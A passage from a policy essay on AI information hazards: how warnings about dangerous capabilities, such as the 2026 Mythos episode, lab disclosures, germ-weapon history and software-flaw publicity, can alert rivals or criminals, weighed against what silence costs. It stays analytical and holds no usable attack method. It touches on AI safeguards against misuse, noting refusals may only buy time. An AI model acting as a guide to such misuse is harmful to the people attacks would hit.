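Others doubted that safety was the only motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell concern for safety from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, confirmed to a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

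By 27 June the department had let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had used the time to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. By then OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group that the government had vetted.

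### Control, speed or both?

The government tightened its control over who could use the models but did nothing to slow their development. None of these measures limited the size of a training run or required a company to finish its safety work before starting the next model. The June letter treated Mythos as something valuable that China must not get, which is consistent with treating AI as a competition with China.

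The essay on the valley of doom anticipated much of this, warning that an alarming event helps only if it makes people fear AI itself. If they instead blame China, terrorists or other bad actors, those who want to go faster will argue that good people need better AI to stop them. The Mythos announcement was a warning about hackers, and Washington responded by promoting AI for defence and keeping the best models from foreigners. A former National Security Council official also argued, in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, that American cybersecurity now depends on maximising the country's lead over China.

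The US government took the most capable public model in America off the market for nearly three weeks, which a government concerned only with winning the AI race would likely have been reluctant to do. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. During those same weeks, a Chinese company released GLM-5.2, an open model that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

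The change also outlasted the crisis. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly settled its terms in early August and would not publish them. Officials are now in the habit of examining models before release, as they were not in March. This could help people who want to restrain AI, because officials could check for loss of control as well as hacking, though nothing obliges them to.

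The announcement seems to have encouraged speed more clearly in China. At a security conference, the founder of the Chinese firm 360 called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China could not leave such a capability solely in American hands. He feared what he called one-way transparency, in which Americans could use AI to find holes in Chinese networks but China could not do the same. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* presents his remarks as part of a familiar pattern in which one country demonstrates a capability and its rivals invest to catch up. The founder sells security software, so he had a commercial reason to be alarmed, and his speech does not show that China invested more.

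Other Chinese reactions were less warlike. One commentary in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* called the limited release a gamble, because Anthropic had publicised what the model could do while refusing to let the public use it. The writer thought that only public disclosure could drive people to defend themselves, but nobody yet knew whether that judgement was right. A publication for Chinese start-ups concluded that open laboratories with weaker models had poor prospects. The Next Web reported that officials in Beijing were seeking a "win-win" tone for AI talks ahead of Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September, while both governments accused each other of bad faith.

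Whether this counts as an attention hazard depends on who was listening. For the 360 founder and for most governments, it was news that a model could do such things, so the announcement was an idea hazard. For specialists it was partly an attention hazard. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a discovery at the frontier. Some of the capability was already within reach, and Anthropic's publicity told people to go and look for it. (Fort gave the models a known flaw to detect, which is easier than searching millions of lines of code for one that nobody has found.)

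So the events of 2026 give the valley argument moderate support. Attention to a dangerous capability did lead American officials to think about rivals before they thought about the technology. It also led an administration that disliked oversight to introduce more of it than two years of general talk about AGI had. Anthropic's choice of subject probably explains part of this difference, because officials already had agencies, laws and habits for dealing with hackers but none for dealing with a machine that escapes its makers.

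### Results that rivals can copy

Leading developers watch one another for signs of what works, and a single public result can change their plans within weeks.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published charts showing that the model did better with more of this training and more time to think, but it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later, on 20 November, and Google released a preview of one on 19 December. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, for anyone to download, along with a paper explaining how it had trained it.

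OpenAI withheld the method behind o1 but published its results, which were enough to show competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. The release was therefore an idea hazard. It was also partly an attention hazard, because researchers had known for years that models do better when they write out their steps, and OpenAI's charts gave them reason to take this more seriously.

It is harder to say how much time OpenAI's announcement saved its rivals. DeepSeek was already working on related methods, having published the reinforcement-learning technique behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas. Without o1, DeepSeek might have needed a few more months to commit to them. R1's paper probably saved other developers more time, since it described the method as well as reporting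 the result.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) worried about this kind of spillover from safety tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Sharing the results of tests for dangerous abilities may prompt others to invest in those abilities. Because dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, the results may also show competitors how good an unreleased product is and lead them to rush their own. Techniques for drawing out hidden abilities are riskier still, because a competitor or a criminal can reuse them.

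Two publications in November 2026 show leading developers handling this risk in opposite ways. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers.

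On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its successive base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Developers call the errors in this prediction "pretraining loss", after the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI added that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. METR calculated from the published numbers that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

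OpenAI's record suggests that something other than size is making its models better, though it doesn't explain what. A competitor that had moved its best people from pretraining to reinforcement learning might now move some of them back. Competitors have had only two weeks to respond, so nobody can yet tell whether any have.

These disclosures pose different kinds of hazard. The evidence that Anthropic withheld was not public, so releasing it could not have been an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. It would have been a data hazard if it contained usable methods, or an idea hazard if it only showed that some approach worked. OpenAI's record was an idea hazard, since outsiders had not known that its progress in pretraining had sped up so much. METR's calculation from that record is the closest of these to a pure attention hazard. It added no new facts about OpenAI's models, but used numbers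 that anyone could download to make the comparison most likely to draw a rival's attention.

### Does it matter if rivals know where they stand?

Anthropic redacted details that might help competitors but still reported that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. Competitors could react to that news alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that reaction.

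In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, each with a randomly assigned skill level. Each team then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team, so its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team builds the AI, and the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 minus that team's care. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's safe success.

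Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ and takes care s. To overtake, the other team must take less care than the leader by at least Δ, so it can expect about s − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. It will therefore stay behind as long as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as that limit allows, because more care makes its own victory safer. With total enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.9, its level of care is 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%. With a lead of 0.3, the chance is 70%, so a race between enemies is more dangerous when it is close.

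The three authors also considered teams that know only their own skill, and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Here is the chance of disaster with two teams, averaged over the skills that chance might give them:

| What the teams know | Skill from 0 to 1, e = 1 | Skill from 0 to 4, e = 1 | Skill from 0 to 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill only | 67% | 8% | 56% |
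| Both teams' skill | 67% | 23% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information increases the danger, and in every column the danger is lowest when teams know no one's ability, including their own. But AI companies know their own abilities, so the practical choice is between the second row, where each team knows only its own ability, and the third, where it also knows its rival's. The safer row varies by column. If skill matters a lot compared with care, knowing the rival's position nearly triples the danger, because teams that find they are close together cut corners. In the last column, where each team values the other's success half as much as its own, knowing the rival's position makes disaster less likely.

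Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors later modelled technology races between states, again assuming that competitors can trade safety for speed. Shevlane and colleagues cite their work for the worry that developers who learn they are falling behind will sacrifice safety to catch up. This danger differs slightly from that of a close race. In the 2013 model, a team that learns it is hopelessly behind gains nothing by being reckless. Real companies that fall behind still have customers to keep and investors to reassure, so they may cut corners even with no hope of reaching AGI first.

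Neither model deserves much weight as a forecast. The 2013 version has one finish line and one winner, and each team chooses its level of care once. It also assumes that the teams know how dangerous carelessness is, but a developer that thinks disaster is impossible would take no care, however large its lead. And in the model, taking care only lowers a team's chance of winning, whereas a company that sells AI to banks loses business when its agents break into other people's systems.

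With those limits, the model gives some support to what Anthropic did. Evidence that helps a rival catch up shrinks the leader's advantage, and with total enmity, each 0.1 cut from a lead of less than 1 raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. Evidence that only shows where the developers stand could raise or lower the risk, because OpenAI's record might persuade a competitor either that it has nearly caught up and should hurry, or that OpenAI is out of reach. On this reasoning, the worst publication is one that both helps the pursuers and shows them that the leader is close.

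Shevlane and colleagues suggest a compromise for results that developers share with one another. Companies would promptly report unexpected safety problems, but describe the training only roughly unless the training method caused the problem. For dangerous abilities, they would announce only that a model had passed some high threshold, and withhold finer detail until release. METR's published estimate, with most of the best evidence redacted, is similar.

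## Which dangerous capabilities can lower-tier actors still overlook?

A fraud gang might benefit greatly from learning that an AI tool it already pays for can do something the gang has never tried, though it has no use for a chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss. Publicity about that one use could still be dangerous, however crowded the race to AGI has become.

Criminals are most likely to miss abilities that nobody advertised. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, points out that general-purpose models can excel at finding flaws in software although nobody built them for that job. DeSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects the same ability to make software much safer eventually, but sees a "critical window of risk" before then. (Google sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to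 sound worried.)

### Between hearing about a tool and using it

Machine-learning researchers sometimes argue that a new technique is unlikely to cause harm because nobody has misused it yet. Ovadya and Whittlestone answer that an unused technique could be anywhere on the path to misuse. Criminals may not have heard of it, may have tried it and failed, or may be about to start using it. A warning does the most damage in the first case, but outsiders can't tell the three cases apart.

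By 2019, Face2Face, a system that changes a person's expressions in a video as it plays, had been public for three years, but nobody had turned it into a product that was easy to use. Forgers lacked the engineers to do so, and another newspaper article would not have supplied them. Computer-generated portraits, by contrast, did become easy to use. Researchers could make fairly convincing ones for well over a year before websites let anybody make one instantly. People who ran fake accounts could then use them without changing anything else they did.

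Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet", because a tool that has become easy to use and has proved profitable for criminals is hard to take away. Their account also suggests that publicity is most dangerous in the middle of the progression, when the tool has become easy to use but many criminals have not yet heard of it. Before then, few criminals could use the tool even if they knew about it, and by the late stage most of those who could use it already do.

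Publicity can also keep a misuse going after it has started. Criminals give up on methods that don't pay, but some can't tell whether a method pays. A scammer who has tried cloned voices on a few dozen victims may not know whether they worked better than an ordinary phone call. If the police then announce how much money people have lost to cloned voices, he learns that the method can be profitable and may keep using it.

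By 2019 people had already used synthetic voices for financial crime and face-swapping tools to harass journalists, so some wrongdoers found these uses early. Cases where a warning prompted someone to pursue a dangerous capability are harder to find, and writers on the subject usually cite two from the history of biological weapons. Lewis and colleagues mention both.

### Did a ban inspire Japan's germ weapons?

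The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) describes how the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty inspired Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor. He argued that biological weapons must have significant potential, or nobody would have bothered to ban them. After studying what other countries were doing, he concluded that Japan would fall behind without a programme, and the army agreed.

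Ishii later led Unit 731, which killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners in experiments at its main site in occupied China. If the story about the treaty is true, it is a nearly pure example of an attention hazard. The Protocol contained no instructions, and its prohibitions were plain to any reader. Ishii would have learned from it how other governments viewed the weapons.

Historians are less unanimous than that account suggests. Tsuneishi, a leading Japanese specialist, introduces the same claim with "it is said" in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005). *Factories of Death*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the historian Sheldon Harris, says Ishii became a lobbyist after reading "a report about biological warfare" in 1925, but doesn't connect the report to the treaty. The reviewer also complains about guesswork elsewhere in the book. Harris's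 *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* says Ishii had been won over to biological warfare by 1926 and attributes his rise to ambition, extreme nationalism and a gift for finding powerful patrons.

The date is fairly secure, but Ishii's motive is uncertain. He was trying to win money from sceptical superiors, and "they would not have banned it if it didn't work" was a useful argument for that. He may have used it on the generals without having needed it to convince himself. The treaty would still have caused harm by helping him win backers, but that would be a different harm from the one in the story.

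Ishii would probably have come across the idea anyway. The Soviet Union set up a formal biological weapons programme in 1925, the same year as the Protocol, and Ishii later spent two years visiting research facilities in Europe and America. His laboratory in Tokyo opened only in 1932. For most of the seven years after the treaty, he badly wanted a programme but the army was in no hurry to give him one. If the treaty had never mentioned germs, he might have become interested a few years later, and perhaps the programme would still have begun when it did.

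The weapons also worked much less well than Ishii expected. In 1941 he admitted to a superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". The following year, according to Tsuneishi, an operation in eastern China caused more than 10,000 casualties, all of them Japanese soldiers, and the general staff lost confidence in the approach. Still, Grunden and Tuovinen put the deaths and casualties from Japan's biological warfare, mostly among civilians, somewhere between the tens and the hundreds of thousands. Ishii did terrible harm in pursuing the weapons, even though he seems to have taken away an exaggerated idea of them. People who worry about attention hazards tend to assume instead that the adversary learns something true and useful.

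### Al-Qaeda's memo

The second case rests on a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. It was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed that the computers had been stolen from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce part of the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*.

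Zawahiri listed what he had learned from a book about germ weapons. He wrote first that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, in his account, by worrying aloud again and again about how easily people could make them.

Pita and Gunaratna think he may have had one broadcast in mind. In November 1997, 17 months before the memo, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said how many people in a city the same weight of a germ weapon could kill. Cohen was trying to get Americans to take the danger seriously. A photograph of him holding the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

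Zawahiri's message is good evidence because it was private, so he had no public to impress. But the sentence about the enemy appears in a list of facts that he says the book emphasised, so some of the wording may be the book's. He was also making a case to a colleague who ran al-Qaeda's military operations, and any advocate would argue that "our enemies are frightened of this", as Ishii perhaps did.

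Other accounts of the programme's origin don't mention American warnings. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that the group may have turned to biological weapons out of frustration at its lack of progress on nuclear ones. Harmouch (2026) stresses that al-Qaeda's leaders regarded getting weapons of mass destruction as an obligation years before the attacks of 2001. Bin Laden called it a religious duty in 1998, and al-Qaeda already had a committee for such weapons when it took shape in the early 1990s.

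Al-Qaeda had a committee for weapons of mass destruction, so it hardly needed Cohen to tell it that they existed. But Zawahiri was writing about germ weapons in particular, and the rival accounts mostly concern the whole category. Al-Qaeda could have wanted a weapon of mass destruction for years and given biology little thought until its enemies kept mentioning it. On this reading, the memo is decent evidence that publicity can influence people already interested in the general subject, a possibility the saturation argument tends to leave out.

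The message had modest results. Atif and Zawahiri started their programme the following month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe, failed to get what he needed and complained about money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda had to abandon its laboratory when the invasion came.

Pita and Gunaratna describe a programme that kept failing to recruit the right scientists. The WMD Commission, in its 2005 report to the president on American intelligence, put more weight on what al-Qaeda had achieved. It concluded that the work was further along than analysts had thought, with several sites in Afghanistan, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff. Both descriptions can be right, since the analysts had started with a low estimate. Because the invasion interrupted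 the work, we can't tell how far a better-funded third attempt would have got.

### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

Two disputed cases can't show how often publicity helps attackers. Evidence from computer security comes closer to measuring this. Spies and criminals have known for decades that hacking is worthwhile, so publicity can't alert them to that. If they still rush to exploit a flaw after people publish it, they must have been missing individual opportunities before then.

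The best-known study, *Before We Knew It*, dates from 2012. Its authors, Bilge and Dumitras, worked for the security company Symantec and looked for "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated how long such attacks lasted from the dates on which people published sample attack code. Bilge and Dumitras studied attacks on real victims, using records of when 11 million computers around the world, whose owners had agreed to share this information, had downloaded harmless and malicious files. They searched the records for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any of those files had appeared before the flaw was public.

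"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. For 11 of them, nobody had previously known about these early attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range that eWeek gives as 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

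That multiple is the largest among a small number of flaws. Some of the rise must also have come from the original attackers, who had good reason to use a secret as widely as possible when it was about to lose its value. But those few groups are unlikely to account for all of it. For about ten months on average, a few people exploited a flaw that many others would have wanted to know about.

Attackers have since become much faster. Google's threat analysts publish an average "time to exploit", which xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, explains as the gap between the release of a fix and the first attack that anyone observes. A negative figure means that the attack came first. The series that xm4ch1ne has collected runs as follows:

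| Year | Average days from fix to first observed attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

Security Boulevard's *Mean time to exploit has gone negative* (2026) describes the same fall and adds that another security firm, CrowdStrike, counted 42% more flaws exploited before disclosure than a year earlier.

The 2025 average of −7 days between a fix and the first exploitation doesn't show that publication has stopped mattering, because a few very early attacks can make the average negative. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. The average is (9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7 days, although in nine of the ten cases the attackers waited for the announcement. The real distribution may look nothing like this.

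The date of the first attack also leaves out everyone who attacks later. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 before there was a fix, and three more joined in after Microsoft released fixes in late July. The average includes only the earliest of the five, but the announcement may have helped the later three.

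Rapid7's *Accelerating attack cycle* (2026) reports confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and Rapid7 has a commercial interest in reporting one because it sells detection. The 146 are still a tiny share of the many thousands of serious flaws published each year. Criminals presumably have no use for most of the rest, but they have probably overlooked some.

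Software flaws are an imperfect comparison for AI because publishing a flaw gives away details as well as directing attention. Even a patch released without explanation lets a skilled reader find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one. In Bostrom's terms, this is largely a data hazard. A journalist who reports that AI now makes some kind of fraud easier gives away far less. That is more like remarking that a certain old program is full of security holes, and nobody should expect a 100,000-fold rise in attacks from such a remark. A cleaner test of the effect of attention would compare attacks on pairs of equally well-documented flaws, only one of which had made the headlines.

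A published software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix, and publicity speeds that up. A general ability of AI models has no equivalent fix, and the models keep getting better at it, so a criminal who learns about such an ability can keep using it.

The software figures do show, more narrowly, that people who work in a field for a living still overlook particular openings in it until somebody points them out.

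### What criminals have noticed about AI

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated during 2025. Attackers still got in most often through software flaws. The second most common method was what Mandiant calls "highly interactive, voice-based social engineering", in which a caller talks an employee into giving access.

Ovadya and Whittlestone expected cloned voices to be used in this kind of business. The ranking doesn't show whether they are, since a fluent con artist can pose as someone from the IT department without AI. Mandiant is cautious. It treats AI as an emerging threat to prepare for, insists that companies first get the basics right, and describes adversaries as looking for ways to use the technology. If that is accurate, the typical professional criminal of 2025 knew about AI but was still working out what it was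 good for. The hacker who used Claude against the Mexican government had evidently found one use, but others were still looking, and a specific warning would help them most.

Habit won't hold lower-tier actors back for long. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security that criminals had adopted, was the malicious software Mandiant encountered most often for five years in a row. It appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Criminals who drop a favourite tool that quickly would presumably take up a better one just as fast.

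Cybercriminals also specialise, with one group breaking in and passing the access to a partner. Mandiant found attackers making that hand-off in 22 seconds. A ransomware gang therefore doesn't have to notice every new technique itself, because it can buy access from a group that has.

When lower-tier actors can buy from suppliers, a public warning may do more harm or less. A newspaper report that reaches one supplier may arm a hundred customers who never read a newspaper. But a market full of suppliers would probably have found the technique soon anyway. Suppose 20 suppliers are independently looking for new uses of AI, and each has the same small chance every month of finding a particular one, so that any of them alone would take 40 months on average. The first of the 20 would find it after about two months on average (40 ÷ 20), so publicity saves this market only two months. It would save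 40 months for a lone extremist who has the same monthly chance and nobody to buy from.

Isolated actors outside any criminal market are the most likely to keep overlooking a capability, especially one outside their usual line of work. A phone-fraud ring will hear about better synthetic voices, but a small cult may have no one to tell it that a general-purpose model has become good at something the cult has never thought of trying.

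Reports of misuse can establish the minimum that criminals have noticed, but not how much they have missed, because a gang that has never thought of using a tool leaves no misuse to investigate.

### Are ideas what attackers lack?

Many terrorists would be no more dangerous if they had one more idea for a weapon, because they lack the means to carry it out. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda had plenty of interest in germ weapons but was short of specialists, supplies and money. Aum Shinrikyo was rich and well equipped, but its 1993 attempt at a germ weapon failed because it had only a harmless strain and prepared it badly. Even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of experts, ran into problems that ended some lines of work.

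This objection is nearly decisive for some harms. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay whose author is affiliated with both OpenAI and Harvard, contrasts hacking, which individuals, gangs and states do all the time, with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. These attacks are very rare because people who want to carry them out need materials, manufacturing and a means of delivery, and have to avoid detection throughout.

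The same essay makes an exception for biological weapons, which weakens the objection where it matters most. These weapons are probably the most limited by information, since the equipment may be within reach of many more people. The history of Aum and al-Qaeda is some evidence against this, though neither group had AI that could advise it. The essay is less certain whether attackers or defenders have the advantage here than in hacking.

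Attackers who use software need no materials, and if the tool is ready-made, they need little skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that ready-made tools also attract people with weak motives, such as those who break into computers for fun. These people will not spend a year learning the necessary skills, but they might spend an afternoon on something they have just read about, so the idea may well be the main thing they lack.

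The barriers also fall over time. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that continues, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. Kembery notes that progress could level off, but if costs keep falling, a warning can still do harm when its audience can't yet act on it, because an attacker can remember an idea until it becomes affordable. Zawahiri noticed germ weapons when his organisation had only a few thousand dollars to spend on them.

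If it takes five years before a small group can use a technique, its members have five years to hear about it elsewhere, so an early public warning may make no difference. This is more likely for voice cloning, which gets constant coverage, than for an obscure capability that specialists discuss once and then drop.

### Haven't they read the news?

In 2026, criminals can hardly avoid hearing that AI is dangerous. Past cases support at least the point that would-be attackers can learn of a danger from public sources. Zawahiri got his book and a list of further reading from the open Western literature. In February 2009, a Kuwaiti professor recommended a germ attack on the United States on al-Jazeera, so by then anyone who watched the channel could have had the idea.

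But warnings are dangerous because such people follow the news. Cohen's bag of sugar would have been harmless if al-Qaeda's leaders had ignored American television. The objection holds only if earlier coverage has already done all the harm it can, and Zawahiri's message is slight evidence against that. He wrote that the enemy had drawn his attention by expressing its fears repeatedly. He might have missed a single mention, and the repetition persuaded him that the fear was real. The saturation formula gave each new article the same chance of influencing anyone not yet influenced, but for someone like Zawahiri, the fifth article could have more effect than the first.

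General coverage of AI may even make particular dangers harder to notice. A criminal who reads about AI today will find predictions of mass unemployment, killer robots, fake videos, hacked banks and human extinction, mostly from people with no special knowledge. He learns very little about which of them would suit him. A specific statement from a body that has tested the models would help him much more because, as Bostrom argued, an expert who has compared the possibilities spares an adversary the search. A ranked list from a government laboratory would therefore be harmful, while another article with a vague warning is probably harmless by now.

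### When an assistant does the searching

When Bostrom wrote about attention hazards, an adversary looking for a good idea had to think of it or read widely. An AI assistant can now produce thirty ideas in a minute. If searching takes almost no effort, narrowing the search helps an adversary little, and the argument for keeping quiet may rest on a difficulty that no longer exists.

This is the most serious of the objections, and it gets stronger as open models improve. The companies behind the leading chatbots train them to refuse such requests, but the *Windows on Theory* essay predicts that advances in open models will make it impossible to block this sort of advice permanently, and describes refusals as a way to buy time. Anyone with a model that doesn't refuse could ask it how AI might help with their plans.

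Lower-tier actors can still overlook dangerous capabilities that they never think to ask an AI assistant about. A gang that uses a chatbot only for its emails has missed the other uses because nobody thought to look for them, not because looking took too much effort. If the gang does ask and gets thirty suggestions, it still has to work out which would succeed, which is the problem Bostrom originally described. An assistant's guess is also less persuasive than a warning from an official who has seen the test results, though the assistant might be repeating that warning, because developers train these models on published text.

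Assistants also help people carry out a plan, which makes public warnings more dangerous. Suppose that, for some kind of fraud, assistants triple the number of people skilled enough to attempt it and cut the time each would take to think of it without a warning from two years to three months. If nothing else changes, a public warning now adds 3 × (3 ÷ 24) = 0.375 times as many actor-years of fraud as it did before, so it is much safer to publish. If the time falls only to one year, the figure is 3 × (12 ÷ 24) = 1.5, and the warning is more dangerous than it was before assistants existed. The break-even point is eight months. Whether the time falls below that for a particular kind of fraud depends on how readily people ask their assistants for new ideas, which probably differs between a professional fraudster, who routinely asks about new methods, and an angry loner who has just opened a chatbot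 for the first time.

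## What does saying nothing cost?

People who argue for silence about dangerous AI tend to consider what attackers would learn from a warning, but not what everyone else would fail to do without one. Suppose someone notices a broken lock on a neighbour's back window. Putting up a notice would alert burglars, but it would also tell the family who live there. If nobody says anything, a burglar probably won't find the window tonight, but the lock will still be broken when other burglars come later.

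### Do people repair what nobody talks about?

The best numbers come from software flaws, because researchers can compare the date a company learned of a flaw with the date it released a fix. Companies have reasons to delay a fix, since it takes engineers away from features that sell, and customers rarely blame a company for a flaw they have never heard of.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two co-authors measured the effect of publicity in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT, an American centre that collects reports of flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus. On any given day, a company that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. If a company has a 1% chance each day of releasing a fix for a secret flaw, the fix takes 100 days on average. Making the flaw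 public would raise the daily chance to about 2.5% and cut the average to about 40 days. Keeping it quiet would leave customers exposed for about 60 more days to any attackers who had already found it, and the zero-day study showed that a few often have.

Newer figures come from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products. It reports each flaw privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if there is no fix. Companies fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it reported under this rule between 2019 and 2021, or 93%. They took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Nobody knows how these companies would have behaved without a deadline, and they may have become faster for other reasons.

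In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected product without giving technical details. This creates a small attention hazard, since attackers learn where to look. The team accepted this risk because other companies build on the affected products and need time to prepare their own updates.

Many dangerous uses of AI have no manufacturer who could release a fix, but people can still change their habits. A bank that knows about voice cloning can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and a clerk who gets an urgent call from the finance director can hang up and ring back. These precautions take little effort, but people take them only if somebody has told them why.

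Some of the people who need a warning are very hard to reach in private. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they said that organisations had only months to prepare and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. The manager of a small water company might have learned a lot from that letter, while a professional hacker would have learned little.

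### Lawmakers who have never had the conversation

In a 2026 essay, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that a shortage of ideas is no longer the main obstacle to safer AI. He wrote that companies neglect many precautions researchers have recommended for years, and governments don't require them, because few people in charge have seriously considered that AI might escape human control. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, so he has an interest in saying that briefings matter, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

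According to Segerie, most of the people who organise AI summits or staff the relevant international bodies have never had that conversation. Industry has the most access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one.

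Even groups that get a hearing often hold back. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI. They feared that officials would stop reading if they met a risk they disagreed with, so the final text named none. CeSIA declined to sign, though Segerie admits that it had removed the page about risks from its own website, which Segerie now thinks was a mistake. These groups kept quiet to seem respectable rather than to avoid starting a race, but their silence left officials just as uninformed.

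Segerie doubts that people will eventually understand the risks from events alone, because they recognise a warning sign only if they already know what it is a sign of. After the Mythos announcement, the officials he met took hacking more seriously but drew no wider conclusions, and some asked him whether it was just hype.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that getting lawmakers' attention and informing them is harder than persuading them, since they want to stay alive like everyone else. Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a policy non-profit, and devised its plan to tell lawmakers directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Other policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to this. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, most of whom had not heard of AGI, and 112 of those briefed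 came to support its campaign for binding regulation.

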